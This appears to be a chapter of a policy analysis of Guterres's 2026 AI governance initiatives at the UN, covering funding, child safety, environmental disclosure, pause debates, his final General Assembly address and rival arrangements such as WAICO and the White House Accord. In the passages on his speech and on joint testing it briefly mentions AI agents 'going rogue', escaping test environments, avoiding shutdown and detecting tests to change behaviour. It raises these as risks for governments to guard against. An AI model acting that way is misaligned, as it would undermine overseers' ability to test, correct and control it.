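In February 2026, Guterres told the Delhi summit that his target was $3 billion, the top of his range, UN News reported. Five months later, in Geneva, he asked governments to "back the Fund" but named no contributors. He was about to send the Assembly further recommendations, a year after his first report.

The UN's public tracker for the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, marks the work on financing options as "completed" because Guterres submitted his report on time. This is a fair record of what the Assembly requested, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the money had been found.

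In Geneva, Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure at nearly half a trillion dollars a year. At that rate, companies spend $3 billion in a little over two days, and the $8.58 million that the Digital Cooperation Fund had raised since 2023 in about nine minutes. (Johnson gives the annual figure as $500 trillion, a misprint, since that is several times the world's economic output.) Investors expect data centres to earn a profit, whereas the Global Fund would mostly make grants. The gap still matters for policy, because a few companies' decisions about where to build and what to charge will affect poorer countries' access to AI more than a fund of this size could.

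### The capacity-building network

The network of centres has progressed faster than the Global Fund. In his July 2025 report, Guterres invited governments to create centres for AI training and cooperation and offer them to a UN-supported network. By July 2026, more than 20 countries (about a tenth of the UN's members), including China, had nominated a centre, according to Global Issues' *Guterres*, a report on his speech in Shanghai.

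The scheme is called the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Its centres would share knowledge and help match countries with donated resources they can use, such as a university course for regulators or time on a company's computers. The July 2025 report gives the example of Possible, a health organisation in Nepal, which set up remote clinics with donated equipment and trained community health workers to use AI in diagnosis.

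A government can join the network more easily than it can pay into a fund, because it can nominate a centre that already exists. The number of nominations is therefore a weak measure of new help. Better measures would be how many people the centres train, how much computing time they provide, and whether the trainees still use AI in their work a few years later. Even these figures can mislead. According to the report, more than 87 percent of graduates from a German training programme for officials "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months", but a national strategy is the work of a whole government, and one course is unlikely to have been the main cause.

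Donated services may also benefit the donor. Guterres suggested that companies could provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. A ministry that builds its systems around one company's free computing credits may find it expensive to switch suppliers when the credits run out. The network could reduce this risk by favouring open models and offers from several suppliers. China's participation could widen the choice of suppliers, but it could also make the centres another place where the two leading AI powers compete for customers.

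### The AI Child Safety Pledge

In mid-2026, Guterres also made two direct appeals to companies. He announced the AI Child Safety Pledge in his Geneva speech on 6 July, with three rules for "any system a child can reach":

- Companies must test a system specifically for child safety, with independent oversight, before they deploy it.
- They must not let their AI generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such images.
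- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

Read literally, the pledge would require a company to test nearly all its consumer products, not just toys and homework tools, because children can access most public chatbots whatever the minimum age in the terms of service.

Guterres did not name any company that had accepted the pledge when he announced it. Later that week, France, Spain and Kenya launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, which has 18 member states and several UN agencies, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). The coalition is separate from the pledge, and its members have not necessarily signed it. They promised to give children a voice in the design, rollout and oversight of AI systems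 and to share evidence, UN News reported.

More than 120 organisations and experts urged governments to go further by prohibiting manipulative practices and requiring proof that AI systems likely to affect children are safe before companies sell them, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. 5Rights, the children's rights group that led the campaign, wanted much the same safety test as Guterres, but as a legal duty. A law would apply even to the companies least likely to sign a pledge, whose products may most need testing.

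Outsiders could check some of the promises more easily than others. Researchers could pose as a distressed child and see whether a chatbot offers human help, though a company might prepare for the most obvious test phrases. It would be harder to check whether a system can produce sexual images of children, because creating such images is a crime in many countries, even for a test. To judge the safety testing, outsiders would need the company's results and the name of the independent overseer. In Geneva, Guterres did not say who the overseer should be or what should happen to a company that broke its promises.

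A signature could still have some effect, because consumer-protection authorities in some countries can act against a company that misleads customers about its products. A public promise may therefore create legal risk, which gives companies a reason not to sign unless they are careful and expect to comply.

### The AI Environmental Transparency Initiative

Guterres had launched his other appeal two weeks earlier, on 23 June, at London Climate Action Week. He asked major AI companies to disclose the full environmental impact of their systems, covering carbon, water and land, and to commit to running all data centres on renewable energy by 2030, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026).

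Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. Fortune (2026) reported that governments and local communities were already pressing them, and that opponents of data centres were citing environmental harm to argue for slowing construction. Publishing good figures may make it easier for a company to win permission to build, but companies with bad figures have an incentive to withhold them, which a voluntary scheme allows.

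Only a few companies would need to join for the initiative to matter. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have roughly two-thirds of the data-centre power capacity of the 15 companies ranked by the financial firm Jefferies, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). In Geneva, Guterres said that "a few companies have taken first steps", but he did not say which companies or what steps.

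The environmental promises are easier to verify than the child-safety ones, because a data centre's use of electricity, water and land can be measured. Outsiders can compare some of a company's figures with planning documents and local utility records, but they also need common rules for what to count. Many AI developers rent computers from other companies, so the same water use could appear in both companies' reports or in neither. A "full footprint" might also include chip manufacturing, which another company usually does in another country.

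The 2030 target needs a similar definition. A company can buy enough renewable electricity over a year to match its total consumption while one of its data centres runs partly on gas at night. Guterres asked for renewable energy at "every data centre", which suggests a stricter standard than an annual total for the whole company. A strict reading would also exclude nuclear power, which emits very little carbon but does not normally count as renewable. Unless companies report by site and by hour, two could announce that they had met the target while one burned far more fossil fuel than the other.

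## The last General Assembly address and the responses to it

In June and July 2026, Guterres asked AI companies to disclose their environmental footprint and keep children safe. By September, heads of AI companies had joined growing calls for something more drastic, a slower pace of AI development, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

At a press conference on 16 September, six days before his last address to the general debate, Guterres devoted nearly half his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He named "runaway" AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats. In Geneva in July, he had said that AI was advancing at "runaway speed". Calling AI itself "runaway" is much closer to a warning about loss of control. He was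 still using "existential" loosely, since inequality is not an existential threat in the sense AI researchers usually mean.

Guterres noted that some of the people building AI wanted a pause and many wanted guardrails, and said governments could not ignore their warnings. He did not call for a pause himself, and argued that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said "we need more than good intentions" if AI development should slow when risks become too great.

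### Would a partial pause fail?

The argument against an isolated pause is that competitors would carry on. If three companies were training frontier models and the most cautious one stopped for six months, the technology would still advance almost as fast as before. The cautious company would lose customers and perhaps researchers, and its less cautious rivals would build the most capable systems. A pause by one country could have the same effect on a larger scale.

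Verification matters even if everyone is honest, because outsiders can't tell a real pause from one in which a company stops releasing models but keeps training them. A rival that suspects cheating has a reason to cheat too. If the pause is uneven, work moves to wherever the rules are loosest, which could be another country or a kind of training that the pause doesn't cover.

The history of nuclear testing supports Guterres. In late 1958 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, with no treaty and no agreed inspections. France, which had not joined them, carried out its first test in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The three governments reached a lasting agreement only in 1963, when they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from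 a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections.

A voluntary pause can work, however, if the group is small and its members trust one another. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but scientists largely complied until a conference agreed on safety guidelines the following year. AI companies are also fairly few, but they have investors to repay and governments that see them as strategic assets, so the biologists' example is probably the weaker guide.

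Guterres's argument shows that partial pauses are not enough, but even a pause that fails to stop rivals could do some good. A company with a lead could use part of it for testing and security without falling behind. Stopping at its own expense would also be more convincing evidence of danger than a warning from its chief executive.

A company that has just called for a slowdown could also use his argument as an excuse to continue at full speed, since no global and verifiable pause exists and governments would need years to create one. Guterres might answer that he was telling governments to start work on verification, and in July he had asked for common methods to verify AI risks. But he did not advise worried companies on what to do in the meantime.

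A pause would also be hard to verify. Inspectors could look for large data centres and measure their electricity use, but it would be harder to tell whether the computers were training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to company records and possibly to the machines. Many poorer countries might also oppose a pause that froze the technology while they were still far behind. Guterres had promised them the benefits of AI throughout his term, but did not explain how he would reconcile this with a slower pace.

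### The four tests of power

Guterres gave his last General Assembly address on 22 September. Nearly 130 world leaders gathered in New York for the debate, according to *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, a Reuters report (Slodkowski, 2026). Xi Jinping, who leads one of the two main AI powers, did not attend, and neither did the leaders of India, Germany and South Africa.

Guterres organised the speech around power. He said power was moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", whose reach now extended to politics, the economy and the flow of information (Louis, 2026, *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*). He then said humans were also handing power to machines, with AI agents "going rogue" and autonomous weapons becoming a military reality.

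The remark about rogue agents was new for a September address. In 2023 Guterres had told the Assembly that generative AI might lead humanity into more danger than it could control. He now spoke of agents that were already misbehaving. He had fresh evidence from the Scientific Panel's brief on loss of control, published the day before, although the brief was based mainly on a single incident.

He then described four tests of power: war and peace, inequality, climate change and AI. Mahmud (2026), in *Guterres Warns World Faces Four Defining Tests of Power*, reported that Guterres thought these tests would decide whether the world moved towards cooperation or deeper division. In 2017 he had listed seven threats, and AI was only part of one of them.

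Guterres also used the framework of power to return to his old fear of a Great Fracture. He said the world was irreversibly becoming multipolar, but that this could happen in two ways. One was fragmentation, which he thought was the current course. He called the other "networked multipolarity", in which powers remain connected by trade and technology and accept common rules, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026). For AI, this would mean that the United States and China could keep competing as long as they shared some standards and channels of communication. This goal is more modest than the single universal system he had wanted in 2019, and probably more realistic.

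### What he said about AI

Guterres began the AI passage with a short history, which Moyo (2026) reports in detail in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. He said that territory, industry and finance had once determined the balance of power, and that data, computing capacity and algorithms now increasingly did. He said this new power was in very few hands and was advancing faster than people could understand its consequences. He again reminded the Assembly that he had warned it about AI almost a decade earlier.

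He then said that the danger was not technology but "technology without accountability". This is a good political argument because it lets a government support AI and still accept rules for it. It is less convincing as an account of loss of control. A company could be fully accountable to the courts and still build a system that nobody knows how to control, and better oversight would not by itself provide a way to control it.

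Guterres asked the most of the governments with the most advanced AI. He wanted them to share information on new safety risks, cooperate on testing and evaluation, and work towards common safeguards.

Sharing information is the most practical of these requests. If an AI agent escapes its test environment in one country, developers elsewhere would benefit from knowing how. But a report of a safety failure can also reveal what a system is capable of, or give criminals a method to copy. Cybersecurity researchers deal with a similar problem by telling the affected company first and publishing later. Governments could adopt a similar delay, but they would have to trust one another not to exploit the weakness before anyone fixed it.

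Two governments could test AI models jointly without giving each other access to them. They could agree on a set of tests, run them on their own companies' systems and exchange the results. Each would learn, for example, whether the other's models tried to avoid shutdown, without seeing how they worked. But neither could be sure that the other had tested its best model or reported the results honestly. Even honest results could mislead if the models had detected the tests and changed their behaviour.

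Guterres used more cautious language about the next phase of the UN's work. According to Slodkowski, he asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and the extra safeguards needed. He did not say how fast AI should advance or who should decide. Asking governments to create the conditions in which someone could set a pace is much weaker than asking them to slow AI down.

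At the press conference, he had spoken of identifying when increasingly powerful systems might need stronger safeguards or additional measures, so he may have had in mind a conditional rule. Under such a rule, development would continue until a system reached a certain level of danger, then stop until its developer could show that it was safe. This would be easier to defend than a fixed pause because it would not delay harmless systems. But it would depend entirely on where governments set the threshold and whether tests could detect that a system had crossed it.

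The last of his main requests was for states to work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight. Mahmud reported that he called for "binding" cooperation on AI, but the passages that Slodkowski and Moyo quote do not include that word. The difference matters because a government could support a voluntary framework and reject a binding one.

He was firmest on two points. He said that children must never become "test subjects for unregulated systems", and that nobody should surrender life-and-death decisions to machines and killer robots must have no place in the future. Governments could easily applaud both points, but the terms need definitions. An automatic defibrillator, for example, already decides whether to shock a patient, and few people would want to ban it. He was presumably thinking of weapons, and perhaps of courts and hospitals, as in Geneva.

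Neither of these prohibitions covers rogue agents, although Guterres had mentioned them near the start of the speech. He proposed to address that danger through information-sharing, testing and a framework. He may have judged that governments would accept a prohibition on things they already disapproved of, but not on a type of AI system that their own companies were trying to build.

### The Cold War comparison

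To support his request to the leading AI powers, Guterres pointed to the Cold War. He said that geopolitical rivals had created ways to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent a nuclear catastrophe, and that AI required the same clarity and urgency.

Guterres's earlier nuclear comparisons suggest different institutions. In 2023 he welcomed the idea of a body inspired by the IAEA. In September 2025, according to UN News, he told the Security Council that the world had dealt with dangerous technologies "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" by agreeing rules and building institutions. The September 2026 comparison is about communication between enemies, which does not require an inspectorate.

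Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a more useful comparison for AI than the IAEA. The two countries set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Neither side had to trust the other's intentions or give up a weapon. The American and Chinese governments could similarly agree to warn each other if an AI agent got out of control and attacked foreign computers, so that neither mistook the incident for a deliberate attack.

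Safety technology is another encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States fitted some of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. American officials described the locks in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because they judged that a safer Soviet arsenal was good for Americans too. The same reasoning applies to methods for controlling AI agents, since an uncontrolled system from either the United States or China could harm the other country.

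The comparison has two serious weaknesses, though. First, governments owned the nuclear weapons and could order their own officers to follow an agreement. Private companies build most frontier AI, so governments would also need laws or contracts to bind those companies to any deal. Second, nuclear rivals agreed on what they feared because everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI researchers still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is.

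For a long time, Cold War agreements also did little to slow the arms race. The world had far more nuclear warheads in 1986, when the total peaked at about 70,000, than when the two governments opened their direct line. Communication made an accidental war less likely, but both sides kept building weapons. If the same happened with AI, governments would exchange warnings about incidents while companies released ever more powerful systems. Those warnings could still be worth having, but they would not amount to "responsible pacing".

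The Cold War precedents do not clearly support a central role for the UN either. The two superpowers negotiated the hotline and the rules at sea between themselves. Multilateral talks produced the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only after Washington and Moscow had agreed on its main points. Guterres said global coordination was indispensable because AI affects everyone, but these precedents suggest that the two leading powers would probably have to agree first.

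### Trump's speech and the Security Council

Donald Trump addressed the Assembly on the same day and described AI as a contest. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Moyo. He wanted people to say "superintelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He promised that the United States would encourage its development while monitoring the risks.

Trump's speech contains the main reason Washington would reject a common pace, though he was not necessarily replying to Guterres. If the first country to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, every month of delay is dangerous, and a rule that slows both countries equally appeals only to the one that is behind. American officials could add that the leading country is best placed to set safety standards for everyone else.

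This argument assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built. If it cannot, finishing first gives it no advantage, and racing makes failure more likely because companies have less time for testing. Guterres had made part of this case on 16 September, when he warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reported that he directed the warning at the global competitors in AI. Trump's promise to monitor risks suggests that he did not dismiss the problem completely, but monitoring would slow development only if the government were prepared to act on bad news.

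The Security Council met on AI the next day. OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio of the Scientific Panel took part. The United States rejected global governance of AI, as it had in the Council a year earlier.

Because the United States held a veto, its position ruled out a binding Security Council decision. In an interview before the session, Guterres acknowledged that the Council was paralysed when it came to ending conflicts, according to the Associated Press's *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026).

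Unusually, parts of the AI industry seemed closer to Guterres that week than the American government was on the need to slow down. A little suspicion is reasonable, because a company can call for everyone to slow down knowing that nobody will, and rules for frontier AI might protect the companies that can most easily afford to comply. But a sincerely worried company would also ask for a collective slowdown, since it would lose most by stopping alone. The public statements fit both explanations, so a better test would be whether these companies supported laws that restricted their own next model.

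China's position was more favourable to the UN, at least in principle. Xi did not attend the general debate, but he visited the United States that week. IANS, the Indian news agency that Louis writes for, reported on 24 September that Trump had given him a grand welcome. The two governments best placed to act on Guterres's request were therefore meeting outside the UN.

Other governments were more receptive. Several leaders also called for stronger safeguards during the general debate, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Britain wanted international rules too, but in November it chose to pursue them through the G20. Developing countries had mostly asked for money and skills at the Global Dialogue in July, and Guterres told the Assembly that AI governance must also close the digital divide. He needed their votes, but a framework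 that dealt only with frontier risks would offer them little of what they had requested.

Guterres received a standing ovation, according to Louis, and Slodkowski noted sustained applause for his remarks on a two-state solution in the Middle East, making polluters pay and reforming international institutions. The audience was applauding a man leaving office after ten years, so the ovation is weak evidence of support for his AI proposals.

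### A framework within a year

Guterres raised the framework again on 23 November at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he asked states to develop it within a year. The next day he spoke to the Security Council in an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change.

He told the Council that states should use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to build cooperation. According to Xinhua, he meant that they should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks required. The framework would follow, with "credible and independent oversight". He also said that the companies must be held accountable, arguing that people trusted aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments had held the makers to account.

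Governments would have to do more to act on this comparison than on the Cold War one. An aircraft manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before its aircraft can carry passengers, and a drug company must present evidence from trials before it can sell a medicine. If governments applied "the same standard" to AI, as Guterres demanded, they would need agencies with the power to keep a model off the market. National governments could create these agencies without the UN. But Guterres did not ask for licences, and it is unclear whether he wanted them or was only making a general point about responsibility.

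Much of the speech was about war. Guterres said that current conflicts had become testing grounds for AI-assisted targeting, and that armed groups as well as states could use such systems. He called the possible integration of AI with the command of nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe". He also worried about peace talks, because parties need to agree on what is real before they can agree on peace.

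He also warned that the line between civilian and military uses of technology was blurring. This creates a problem for his plan, because the Panel and the Dialogue are not allowed to address military AI. A framework built on their work would either leave out some of the uses he had just described as most dangerous or need a new mandate, which the military powers would probably resist.

The proposal was still only an outline in early December.

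| Question | What Guterres asked for | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Common baselines, risk evaluation and safeguards for frontier AI | Which systems count, and how much risk is too much |
| Members | A multilateral arrangement, with a special duty for the leading AI powers | Whether it could start without the United States or China |
| Legal form | A "framework" | Whether it would be a treaty, a resolution or a voluntary code |
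| Overseer | "Credible and independent" oversight | Who would do it, and what access they would have to companies |
| Penalties | Accountability for the companies that build AI | What would happen to a company or state that broke the rules |
| Pace | "Responsible pacing" | What would trigger a slowdown, and who would order it |
| Timetable | One year from November 2026 | Who would negotiate, and where |

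The word "framework" does not specify a legal form. The United States already has an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that its standards institute published in 2023 to help organisations find, measure and reduce the risks of their systems. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, by contrast, is a treaty. It committed states to general aims in 1992 and left binding emission targets for rich countries to a later agreement, reached in 1997.

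A year would be enough to negotiate a voluntary agreement on frontier AI, since governments negotiated resolution 79/325 in about eight months. The climate convention took about 15 months of formal negotiations, which was fast for a treaty, and then had to be ratified. A binding agreement on frontier AI by November 2027 is therefore very unlikely, even if the United States changed its position.

Governments could use the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, and the review of the Global Digital Compact that follows it, to adopt a weaker arrangement with a shared list of dangerous capabilities, a set of tests and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. This would meet the literal terms of Guterres's request, but the oversight would be weak if companies could refuse to take part.

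Independent oversight is the hardest part to design. The Scientific Panel has no right to inspect companies. National AI safety institutes have the technical skill and sometimes test models before release, but they answer to their own governments. Private auditors could do the work if companies paid them, which would create a conflict of interest. A new agency would avoid some of these problems, but Guterres's Advisory Body had declined to recommend one.

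He may have left these questions open on purpose. If he had proposed an inspectorate, the United States could have rejected the whole idea immediately. A loose framework gives diplomats room to find something that the United States might tolerate. His failed deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons also suggests that a precise proposal isn't enough to secure an agreement.

But vagueness lets a government endorse a "framework" without accepting any duty, and it left the company heads who wanted a slowdown with no specific proposal from Guterres to support. He also set the one-year deadline with just over five weeks left in office, so somebody else will have to remind governments of it. When he announced the weapons deadline in 2023, he had more than three years left to do so himself.

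### The successor

In early December, the Security Council was still deadlocked over who would succeed Guterres. Any permanent member can veto a candidate, so the United States can block one who seems too eager to regulate AI, and China and Russia can block candidates they dislike. Candidates therefore have good reason to say little about AI until the Council has chosen.

Some of the candidates to succeed Guterres know AI governance or related problems from their current work. Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and has experience inspecting reluctant governments. Costa Rica nominated Rebeca Grynspan, the head of UNCTAD, which has worked on how poorer countries can benefit from AI. Guterres left the work on AI governance unfinished, and neither candidate's background shows whether they would take up his framework.

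No resolution requires the next Secretary-General to pursue a framework, but Guterres's successor will still have some influence over AI. The successor will propose the budget of the UN's digital office and, if governments renew the Scientific Panel in 2029, draw up the next list of members. If the post is vacant in January, an interim head of the UN would have even less authority to press the United States and China on a framework that neither has accepted.

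## AI rules made outside the UN and the question of his influence

Guterres's successor will inherit only the UN's part of international AI governance. China, the White House and groups of rich countries have all made their own arrangements, some before the General Assembly adopted anything on AI. These arrangements give some idea of what governments and companies would have done without him.

### Principles, a treaty and a series of summits

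The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, less than three weeks before Guterres's Panel on Digital Cooperation reported. Under the principles, which are not binding, AI should be transparent, secure and accountable. They have still affected binding law, because the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both define an AI system in nearly the OECD's words.

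The first Trump administration supported these principles. Michael Kratsios spoke in favour of them in Paris when the OECD adopted them, but in 2025 he told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States therefore probably objects in part to the UN itself, where the votes of China and Russia count as much as those of American allies.

The G7's Hiroshima process of 2023 produced a code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI should test for risks before release, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. In 2025 about 20 organisations published answers to an OECD questionnaire on how they apply the code. Nobody audits the answers, but the UN has no equivalent because governments left incident reporting out of the Global Dialogue.

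The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, the same month as the Global Digital Compact. Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights and democracy, and must give people a way to complain. They can apply the same duties to private companies or deal with them differently, and national security is exempt. The United States signed under President Biden but is not bound by these duties unless it ratifies.

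Guterres attended the first of the AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU accepted that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below them. This promise is closer to "responsible pacing" than anything in a UN text, though the companies choose their own thresholds. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later Guterres told the Delhi summit that its discussions would "culminate in the global dialogue", according to Digital Watch's transcript, but the summits had developed separately and were not accountable to the UN.

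### China's new organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twenty-two of them were African or Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

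*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, lists 37 WAICO members. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but not India or any member of the G7 or the EU. According to a Chinese estimate, the members together have nearly half of the world's land and population, though China accounts for a large part of both totals.

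WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The organization's main priority is capacity-building. It also plans to match countries' needs with suppliers and help the UN implement the Global Digital Compact. SESEC thought it an open question whether members would get real pluralism or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

In 2025 Chinese officials described the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they called the "main channel" for AI governance (Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*). WAICO operates outside the UN system, however (Caixin Global, 2026). Guterres attended the signing of its founding agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The next day, at an event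 celebrating WAICO, he politely put the UN first, telling his hosts that every nation needed a seat at the table and that "the table has now been built" through the Global Dialogue.

### The White House Accord and the Manchester Compact

On 29 September 2026, a week after Guterres's last address, Donald Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legal rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

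Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. Although Guterres had asked for independent oversight a week before the signing, Basu's explanation is much more plausible than his influence, because the American government had just rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council.

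The British proposal is closer to what Guterres wanted. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A week earlier, in Barbados, Guterres had asked for an AI risk management framework, but Britain had worked on frontier AI since the Bletchley summit, and its interest in the subject did not depend on him. The G20 is a useful place to negotiate because it includes both the United States and China, though their membership also makes agreement difficult.

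### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Members | Binding? | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | OECD members and some others | No | Transparent, secure and accountable AI | Governments, with OECD reviews of progress |
| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | G7, with a code for AI developers | No | Risk testing, security, incident reporting | Companies report on themselves |
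| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it, including non-European ones | Yes, for those states | Respect for human rights and democracy in the use of AI | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties |
| AI summits (2023–2026) | Varies by summit | No | Declarations by states, safety thresholds from companies | Mostly the companies themselves |
| WAICO (2026) | 37 states | A treaty, mainly to set up the organisation | Cooperation and capacity-building | Its Council oversees the work; no inspectors |
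| White House Accord (2026) | Six American companies | No | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Company staff, outside auditors and boards |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members, if they agree | Undecided | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Undecided |
| UN track (2024–2026) | All 193 UN member states | No | Discussion, scientific assessment and voluntary help | The Scientific Panel assesses evidence but inspects nobody |

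Only the UN gives every state a seat automatically. WAICO says any state can join, but a government must sign an agreement that China drafted and accept a headquarters in Shanghai. The UN also has a scientific panel on AI whose members were appointed by the General Assembly. This is a real change for the 118 countries that, according to the Advisory Body, took part in none of seven earlier initiatives.

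The UN track imposes no obligations and has no inspectors, but those weaknesses are common. Of the other existing arrangements, only the Council of Europe's convention creates legal duties for how governments use AI, and the Accord's auditors will work for the companies they examine. The UN track differs more clearly in lacking American consent. The United States took part in the OECD and G7 processes, and its leading companies signed the Accord, so the rules most likely to affect frontier AI are ones that the US government or those companies agreed to.

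National and regional law goes further than any of these agreements. The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies, including developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before Guterres had made a specific proposal on civilian AI in any of his September addresses.

### When a Secretary-General changes norms

Scholars sometimes describe the Secretary-General as a "norm entrepreneur", someone who proposes a standard of behaviour and persuades others to accept it. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, placed this role between quiet mediation and public advocacy in his *Foreword* to a book on the office (Annan, 2006). He wrote that governments often look to the Secretary-General for a first text but "almost never" accept it unchanged. The skill is to ask governments for more than they planned to do without exceeding "what the traffic will bear". Annan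 appointed expert panels partly because their members' names could make an idea look less utopian.

Some Secretaries-General had more direct means of influence. *The secretary-general as norm entrepreneur* (Johnstone, 2007) gives the example of Dag Hammarskjöld, who helped invent armed peacekeeping in 1956 and set out principles that people still use in debates about it. Hammarskjöld could apply his principles because the UN ran the operation. Guterres had no AI company or regulator to run, so he depended much more on persuasion.

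A better comparison is the "responsibility to protect", the idea that the world should act when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. It dates from 2001, and the General Assembly adopted resolutions on it in 2005 and 2009. Madokoro (2015) concluded that Annan and Ban Ki-moon could play a "contributing role" by persuading states to legitimise the norm together. Governments still argue about when to act on it, so even a successful norm may not settle much in practice.

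Ravndal (2020), in *A Guardian of the UN Charter*, is a little more optimistic, arguing that a Secretary-General has real authority to shape policies and mobilise support because the office represents the UN as a whole. But people also expect the Secretary-General to step in when other parts of the UN cannot act, and to take the blame when things go wrong. This fits Guterres's last year in office, when he asked for an AI framework that the Security Council could not impose.

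### Three proposals traced

The Global Digital Compact is the clearest case of Guterres's influence. His Panel on Digital Cooperation suggested a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" in 2019, he proposed the Compact by name in 2021, and governments adopted it in 2024. This sequence closely matches Annan's description, including the changes governments made along the way.

The part on AI is harder to credit to him. AI was an afterthought in his 2021 proposal, but by May 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, it was one of three areas in which he considered cooperation urgent, according to the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). Guterres had set up a process for digital policy in general, and the new interest in AI gave it a much more important subject.

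Guterres has a weaker claim to originality on the Scientific Panel. He first promised an expert body on AI in 2020, but Canada and France had already announced plans in December 2018 for an international AI panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. Their project became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, with only 15 founding members. Guterres and his experts helped bring this existing idea into an institution to which every state belongs.

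Guterres also adopted an existing idea on autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. Two years later Guterres asked for a treaty along the same lines, but he added a deadline, which the main military powers would not accept.

### How much would have happened anyway

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably explains the timing of these initiatives better than anything Guterres did. Within a year, the G7 had started the Hiroshima process, Britain had held the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping had announced his AI governance initiative and Guterres had appointed the Advisory Body. But the release does not explain why governments also wanted a UN panel when they already had a scientific report from the Bletchley process.

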